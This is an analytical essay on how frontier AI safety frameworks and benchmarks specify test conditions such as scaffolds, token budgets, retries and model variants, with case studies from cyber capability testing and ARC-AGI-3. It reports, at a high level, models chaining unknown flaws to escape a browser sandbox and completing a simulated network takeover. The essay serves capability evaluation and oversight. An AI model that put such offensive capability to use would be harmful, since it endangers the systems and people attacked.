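The summary in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) leaves more test conditions unclear. "The right tools" could mean the tools a competent attacker would choose, or whichever tools turned out to work. "Access" could mean access to the target, such as its source code or a connection to its network, or access to the model, because OpenAI offers its strongest cyber capabilities only through an approval programme called Daybreak. "Without a person guiding each step" is a weaker condition than "without human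 intervention", because a person could choose the target, discard failed approaches and restart the model several times without guiding each step.

OpenAI published two kinds of evidence. The first was automated testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. On this set, Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit.

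The second kind was expert-led assessment against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack triggered by opening an HTML file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which is meant to confine a web page, and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

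OpenAI said less about the conditions. It noted that the results reflected Daybreak Blue access, one of the programme's tiers, and not the default product, which partly describes the model variant. The text of the announcement doesn't identify the scaffold, the number of attempts or any time limit. It also doesn't describe what the experts did in the expert-led assessments, although the first alternative applies only if no human intervenes.

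The published evidence supports well the claim that Astra can break into well-defended software under some conditions. This is a serious finding, and most of the missing details affect it little if capability is defined as success under only one set of conditions, as in Harding and Sharadin's definition. The number of attempts does matter, because their definition requires reliable success, and one working attack in 200 tries would show less reliability than one in two. The evidence is thinner for the claims of "many" and "all severity levels", since the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation and may have had more evidence than it published.

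The omissions would cause more trouble if a rival company announced that its own model fell short of a similar threshold, because nobody could tell from OpenAI's account whether the rival had tested as hard as OpenAI did.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, followed on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a tool for finding and validating exploitable flaws. OpenAI researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Each count covers a single piece of software, so the figures don't show how many systems the model can break into. They also don't separate the researchers' contribution from the model's.

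OpenAI also classifies this model as Critical. It outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. Critical is the top level, so the improvement does not change the classification. A threshold claim should still identify the variant, because "Astra" could mean the default product, the version with Daybreak access or the base for a specialised model, and their scores differ.

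### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set an unusually precise elicitation condition. Its third safety level covered models that could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have had to consider up to $1 million of such work.

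A limit like this makes it possible to conclude that a model lacks a capability. But under the 1% figure, a model that cost less to develop received a smaller allowance, even though an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. It was also unclear whether the cost of running the model during the test counted toward the limit.

Anthropic dropped the figure when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Version 2.2, from May 2025 and since replaced, defines its thresholds by whom a model could help or whose work it could do. One threshold is significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Another is fully automating the work of an "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at Anthropic. "Remote-only" usefully excludes tasks that require a physical presence. The policy sets the other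 conditions in its testing rules, under which testers use models without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to add expected harm on a severe scale. A tester would need the scenarios to know what the actor has and what counts as success. The accompanying policy is to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the test covers the kinds of system people are likely to build with it.

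One of DeepMind's levels for AI research limits computation indirectly, by requiring that a model be able to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". If a team costs $5 million a year, a system that needed $50 million of computing to do the same work would not meet the cost condition. The condition also limits repeated attempts, since each attempt costs money. A cost limit suits this threshold because the threshold is about replacing paid work. It would suit a weapons threshold less well, because an attacker may be willing to pay far more than the going rate.

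The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets rules for elicitation but contains no capability levels of its own. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, including fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjustments to test-time compute (another name for inference compute), rate limits, scaffolding and tools.

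It sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could realistically manage, and it must match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools in the company's planned products and in existing products that use similar models. The second standard is valuable because it covers risks that involve no attacker. Evaluators must also have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

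The table shows where each text deals with each condition. "Descriptor" means the threshold itself, and "policy" means separate rules for testing. Because the Code has no levels, everything in its column is policy.

| Condition | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Descriptor, in two Critical thresholds; kind of tool not stated | Policy | Policy, as part of "augmentations" | Policy |
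| Scaffold | Policy: best available | Policy: what a realistic attacker would have | Policy: "appropriate" | Policy: state of the art |
| Inference compute | Policy: top settings, no budget | No figure | Descriptor, in one level, through total cost | Policy: no figure |
| Time and attempts | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere, except through total cost | Policy: long runs and repeats, no figure |
| Model variant | Policy: almost no safety refusals | Policy: no safety training, basic fine-tuning | Not named | Policy: fine-tuning |
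| Human help | Descriptor, in most thresholds | Descriptor | Descriptor, through the actor's resources | Policy: match likely misusers |

A reasonable explanation for the pattern is that companies write thresholds around a feared event, such as a novice making a weapon. That event includes the person but not the token budget. A test needs both, however, and a company can change its testing policy without appearing to move the threshold.

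### Scales for general capability

Some scales measure AI progress in general and have no safeguards attached. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) defines levels by comparison with skilled adults. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th. The scale treats autonomy separately, so a system can be highly capable while people use it only as a tool.

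These definitions don't specify the system's tools or budget, though the paper does discuss the tools of the human comparison group. In its example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has none of a modern car's safety aids would be uninformative. A percentile therefore depends on the conditions for both the system and the human comparison group.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, consist of nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. Some of the descriptors include conditions, but these concern the task. For example, the third level for vision allows for some variation in lighting and in the appearance of objects. This helps a reader judge whether a system would work in a factory, but it doesn't show how many attempts the system had or how much computation it used. These details matter less for describing broad trends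 than for deciding whether a company may release a model.

### The dispute over general wording

The companies' main argument for general wording is that elicitation techniques change quickly. If a threshold had required testing with the best scaffold of 2023, the tests would have underestimated later models. OpenAI's policy of using the best scaffold available at the time avoids this problem without requiring changes to the threshold's text. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also supports general wording, because if the Critical threshold had been tied to that benchmark, OpenAI would have had to keep using a test it no longer trusted.

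OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for safety standards shared between companies. These standards would have to accommodate different technical approaches, and interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". This is plausible, since a group that can weigh an expert's doubts about a test is likely to make better decisions than one that only compares a score with a threshold.

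Critics reply that general wording leaves outsiders with little to hold a company to. ailabwatch considers the *Preparedness Framework* not much of a commitment and complains that it contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. Those appear in system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes about individual models, and ailabwatch considers them mixed in quality. It is particularly worried about the cyber thresholds, because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The criticism is slightly too strong, since the framework does have rules on settings, variants and scaffolds, but ailabwatch is right that it contains almost nothing about the tests and the scores needed to pass them.

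*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so much of the shortfall came from criteria on which no company did well. One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of likely threat actors. OpenAI's framework clearly states the aim of matching those efforts, but a justification would also have to compare the attacker's money, skill and time with the tester's.

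The argument from new techniques is a good reason to leave the choice of scaffold open, but a much weaker reason to omit the budget, the number of attempts or the amount of human help, because a better scaffold doesn't make these obsolete. Relying on judgement doesn't remove the need to specify them either. If one member of the Safety Advisory Group has a criminal gang in mind and another has a state agency, they are judging different claims, however they weigh the evidence.

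### A threshold that needs no elicitation

OpenAI has recently proposed a measure that would avoid most of these conditions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for common limits on development based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

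L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main dataset. The model whose mathematical results Pachocki calls groundbreaking scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.5 and 2.1, which is roughly like choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

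The measure applies to a base model, before anyone adds tools, a scaffold or reasoning training. The model is not given a task to complete, so there are no attempts to count or refusals to remove. The two hypothetical laboratories that disagreed over a token budget would get the same figure from the same text.

But a perplexity threshold would miss much of what makes a system dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph even though almost three years separate them, so a perplexity threshold would have put them at about the same level. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning models and from training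 after the base model was complete. This is presumably one reason OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity also depends on test conditions. thezvi notes that the score varies with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI reported results on its own internal codebase, which other companies don't have. For two companies to compare their scores, a shared perplexity limit would therefore have to specify the text and a way to correct for different tokenizers.

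## Tools and scaffolds

In a test of an AI agent, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A ReAct scaffold, one of the simplest designs, does little more than repeat this loop until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

### What a scaffold does during a test

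Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a large program. The model reads some files, tries a fix, and runs the program's tests, which fail. The scaffold can raise or lower the model's chances of success at several points.

*Context management* determines what the model sees on each call. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces more than that. The scaffold may delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary (compaction), or let the model keep notes. It may also keep or discard the private reasoning the model wrote before each action. If the scaffold deletes the record of a failed fix, the model may try the same fix again. A summary can prevent this, but it may also omit details the model needs later.

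*Tool calls* let the model act. The model writes a request such as "run the tests", and the scaffold has to recognise the request, carry it out and return the output in a usable form. This often goes wrong. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with language models used to search some of the logs for problems. On two benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call. On the three benchmarks whose logs were searched for obstacles, agents had met one, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so the figure overstates how much the obstacles lowered scores.

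*Error recovery* depends on whether the scaffold shows the model the error message and lets it try again, or ends the run. Kapoor and colleagues reported that agents that corrected an error partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and recovery is presumably easier on easier tasks.

*Sub-agents* divide the work among several calls to the model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a scaffold called Triframe in its measurements (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). Before each action, one sub-agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. Rating the proposals can stop a bad command before it does damage, but the raters can also reject a good one, and every extra call uses tokens that the model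 could have spent on the task.

A scaffold's instructions can also contradict those of the test. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to leave the answer blank if they cannot find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold told agents to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models therefore explained why they were not answering, and the scoring program treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

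### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of a scaffold changing a result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a human baseline player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

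S = (h/a)²

with a cap for levels that the AI completes faster than the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Forgetting is therefore expensive, because an agent that has to rediscover a rule uses extra actions and the formula squares the loss.

ARC Prize originally wanted as little scaffolding as possible. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the official leaderboard should measure the AI's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a specialised harness. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The paper supports this choice with results from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness builders had worked from three other games, so their design transferred to one new game but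 not the other.

In July, OpenAI challenged the official set-up, under which its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with reasoning retained and compaction enabled. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

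François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue", since providers offer different settings.

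When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of results for it the same day, both on games that ARC Prize keeps off its public website. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context-management features. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, the two features OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

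| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points, slightly less than the 37.2 points between the quoted figures. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference to the score. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

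The scores are probably higher because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again on every move, which is the explanation OpenAI had given for Sol. Extra computation does not explain the increase, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between providers. OpenAI's announcement highlighted 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026), and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the company declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived based on that score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. TNW also reports that OpenAI sent journalists an advance draft of the announcement with a score of 98.6%. This matches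 the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the effort setting with the best score.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its own coverage did, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement of about 55 points is still very large, but the other 37 points of the apparent gain came with the change of harness.

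If a level descriptor had read "can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a typical person", with a cut score of 80%, Astra would have met the level with only one of the two harnesses.

### Studies that hold the model fixed

ARC-AGI-3 depends on memory more than most benchmarks do, so its 37-point gap may not be typical. On other tasks, researchers who tested the same model with several scaffolds found effects ranging from almost nothing to nearly 30 points.

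Kapoor and colleagues compared two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models. They also compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks.

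METR tested whether its own general scaffolds led it to underestimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and ran GPT-5 with Triframe and with OpenAI's Codex. It resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

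This result is surprising, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into these scaffolds. METR's explanation is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its tests involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also tried quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, but this barely changed the result. It did not test a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialised for Codex, which might have done better.

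*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger effects. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

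The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop's design. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which makes the results less informative about how the models perform in normal use.

In software engineering, leaderboard results suggest that scaffolds have large effects on scores, but a more controlled comparison found smaller ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the leaderboard for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Where a model appeared with at least two scaffolds, the typical spread between its scores was 15.6 points. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, so some of the larger spread is variation between submissions.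 The teams also chose their own combinations of model and scaffold and submitted them at different times. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran each scaffold on the same tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points for a given model. Tokens used per solved task varied by up to 40 times.

More elaborate or expensive scaffolds don't reliably help. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) collects results from a benchmark called CocoaBench, where GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with Codex at $0.70 per task and 36.6% with a scaffold that cost $2.30 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all its extra components turned off.

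Revising a scaffold doesn't reliably help either. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice, without human edits. The average score on games not used for development rose by 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Of the 27 harnesses, 15 improved and 12 got worse. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the same benchmark when the agent could keep changing its memory, skills and tools during a run, so the method of revision probably matters.

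Equal scores can also conceal a scaffold's effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the results disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With each scaffold, the model must have solved six tasks that it failed with the other. This makes no difference to a descriptor such as "can do most of these tasks", but it could determine whether the model meets one that requires a particular skill, such as repairing a broken software installation.

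A tester therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding the same amount to every score, because the effect depends on both the model and the task. Changing the scaffold can even change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking, where a value near 1 means close agreement. It found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, although the Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain.

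### What a descriptor could specify

A descriptor could name one scaffold, describe a class of scaffolds, list the permitted tools, or require the best scaffold publicly available on a stated date.

| Specification | Comparability across models | Bias towards particular models | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named scaffold and version | High, since every model runs in the same software | High if its design suits one company's models | Fast |
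| A class of scaffolds | Moderate; depends on how tightly the text defines the class | Lower, since testers can choose a suitable member | Slow |
| A tool list | Low, since memory and error handling can still differ | Low on paper, but testers' other choices can bring it back | Slow, until new kinds of tool appear |
| Best publicly available on a stated date | Moderate; models get the same opportunity but different software | Favours models that attract more scaffold builders | Predictable, since the date shows when the claim is out of date |

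Naming one scaffold is the easiest rule to check. The rule has to specify the version, because developers often change their scaffolds. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a study in which the same model attempted 50 software tasks with 35 successive releases of a scaffold called Qwen Code. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Fixing the version removes this variation, but later models may rely on features that the old version lacks. Sol's trouble with the original ARC-AGI-3 harness is an example.

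Specifying a class of scaffold avoids tying the descriptor to one product. A suitable description might be "a single-agent loop that can run code, retains the model's reasoning and summarises old messages". This detail is necessary because both of ARC Prize's harnesses would fit a broader description such as "a single-agent loop with some form of memory", and Astra's score could still be 62.7% or 99.9% depending on which one was used.

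A tool list is the weakest option on its own. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution switched off unless it says otherwise, so the list for both Astra runs would have been empty. A tool list also doesn't determine how many tokens a task takes. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a small open model completed a software task with 17,416 tokens in one scaffold and 2,418,828 in another. Under a modest token budget, it would have passed only with the first scaffold.

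The "best publicly available" rule is closest to what a misuse threshold needs, since an attacker can also download the best scaffold. But Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer may not find that scaffold before release. The rule should therefore specify how thoroughly testers must search for it.

The descriptor should also say how testers choose a scaffold. If they try ten on the test itself and report the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. They should choose the scaffold on separate practice tasks, then use it on the test. Lehmann and Vahdati's results show why the separation matters, since gains on the games that models used for development exceeded gains on other games by an average of 5.6 points.

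The word "publicly" is too narrow for thresholds about AI research inside a company. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement concerns the help its own researchers get, and they may have a better scaffold than anyone outside. For that threshold, the rule should cover the best scaffold available to OpenAI's staff.

### Whether the provider's scaffold belongs to the system

One reason to count retained reasoning as part of the system is that OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task and sells them with software that does this. A test that discards the reasoning measures a setup few customers would choose. In the terms used for school tests, retaining it looks more like an accommodation than a modification, because the human players of ARC-AGI-3 could remember their earlier thinking.

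It is also hard to keep the provider's software out of a test. ARC Prize acknowledges in its technical paper that a model might use tools behind the provider's interface, where the tester cannot see them. It expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to move behind the interface too, and gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A rule that excludes a feature while it is a separate setting, but counts it once the provider moves it behind the interface, can produce different verdicts on the same capability.

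The main argument for treating the scaffold as part of the test is that it makes results easier to compare. If each company uses its own scaffold, a higher score may reflect better engineering around an equally capable model. A provider can also change its software without notice, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve. Without a common scaffold, a company could gradually add task-specific help and still describe the result as its normal product.

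*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models among the conditions for a valid assessment. These conflict when two models need different settings to perform well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* suggests choosing the test setup according to the claim being made. If the claim is about the underlying model, testers should use several scaffolds and report how much the conclusion changes between them. If it is about a deployed system, that system's scaffold is part of what they are measuring.

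AI safety thresholds mostly concern what a system could do in the world, so the provider's general-purpose scaffold should normally count as part of the system. The system should include features that any customer can use for any task, but not software written for the benchmark, a distinction Chollet draws. A score from a common scaffold should also be reported, because it is better for comparing the capabilities of the models themselves.

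A model's score with its provider's scaffold may not be the highest it can reach. In METR's tests, Claude Code and Codex did no better than simpler scaffolds. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, but Lehmann and Vahdati report that harnesses built with human guidance have reached 100% with the same model. Some of that improvement may come from what the builders knew about the games. Still, a company that wants to claim its model is below a misuse threshold has to consider scaffolds other than its own.

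The line is harder to draw when the model writes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players could not run code. But Astra wrote the programs during the test, so the skill in them came from the system under test. A descriptor could permit any tools the system builds during the test, provided that it begins with a stated set of tools and no human edits what it builds.

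## Inference compute, time limits and repeated attempts

A model that writes its own tools during a test uses up part of its budget doing so. Testers usually set that budget as a maximum number of tokens, amount of money or length of time, and they also decide how many attempts the model may have. Readers often can't find out what these limits were. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 sources that describe how testers ran seven well-known tests. Of them, 69% didn't state a token limit, 77% didn't state a time limit and 56% didn't state how many attempts the model had at each task.

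Most of the best evidence on budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where McFadyen works.

### How scores rise with the token budget

Testers can plot a model's score against its token budget using one set of long runs. They give the model a large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first solved each task. If it solved a task after 8 million tokens, the task counts as a failure under a 5-million-token cap and a success under a 10-million-token cap.

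In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported curves from joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' cyber abilities. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate S rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget T:

S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T

Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same number of points, b. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

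AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

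A large token budget costs little for an attacker with one target. At the 50-million-token cap, the average attempt cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testers face higher costs because they need to make several attempts at each of many tasks. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $7,100 for one model.

A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. In AISI's fit, tokens grow as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task eight times as long needs roughly four to eight times as many tokens. The relationship is noisy, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

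A model's time horizon depends on its token budget. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A model could therefore meet a descriptor that refers to "a professional's working day" only at the higher budget.

Newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones. Goemans and colleagues attribute this partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outcomes and has made models better at using long reasoning. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, cyber time horizons rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A cap that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low to show much of what this year's models can do.

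### Where the curves level off

Extra tokens help more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with token caps well above the usual ones. The table gives the average gain from raising each cap. Where published caps vary, the "usual cap" is the highest published one.

| Test | Usual cap, in tokens | Raised cap, in tokens | Increase in cap | Average gain, in points |
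|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

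The gains in the two software tests are small partly because their caps increased only slightly. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. HealthBench is a more convincing case of levelling off, since a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by more than eight points.

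To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling before the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as flat if g, the gain in score per tenfold increase in tokens, is below one percentage point. A model that went from 60% to 60.2% in the last doubling of tokens would have a g of about 0.7, so its curve would be flat. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber challenges were still improving at 50 million.

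A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit, but it can also result from how the test was run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and stopped an attempt when a model kept submitting nearly the same answer. When models received no feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. More tokens would not have helped those attempts, although a scaffold that prompted the model to change its approach might have. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. The proportion of failures that ran out of tokens is worth reporting alongside the score because it shows how much the budget limited the model.

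### One long attempt or several short ones

A total budget of 10 million tokens could pay for one long attempt or ten attempts of 1 million each. If p(B) is the chance of success in a single attempt with budget B, splitting the budget into k independent attempts gives a chance of at least one success of

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

Splitting a token budget across several attempts gives a model more chances to succeed but makes each attempt less likely to succeed. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget across ten attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average result rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A model can often answer an exam question quickly, whereas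 a software task may require a long investigation before a fix is possible.

Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. AISI's network simulation, The Last Ones, is an even clearer case, because no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a descriptor allowed "100 million tokens" for such a task, testers would get a high score by using them all in one attempt and probably zero by splitting them across ten.

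### The mathematics of retries

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed 22 steps on average, and its performance was still improving with more tokens when it reached the 100 million limit.

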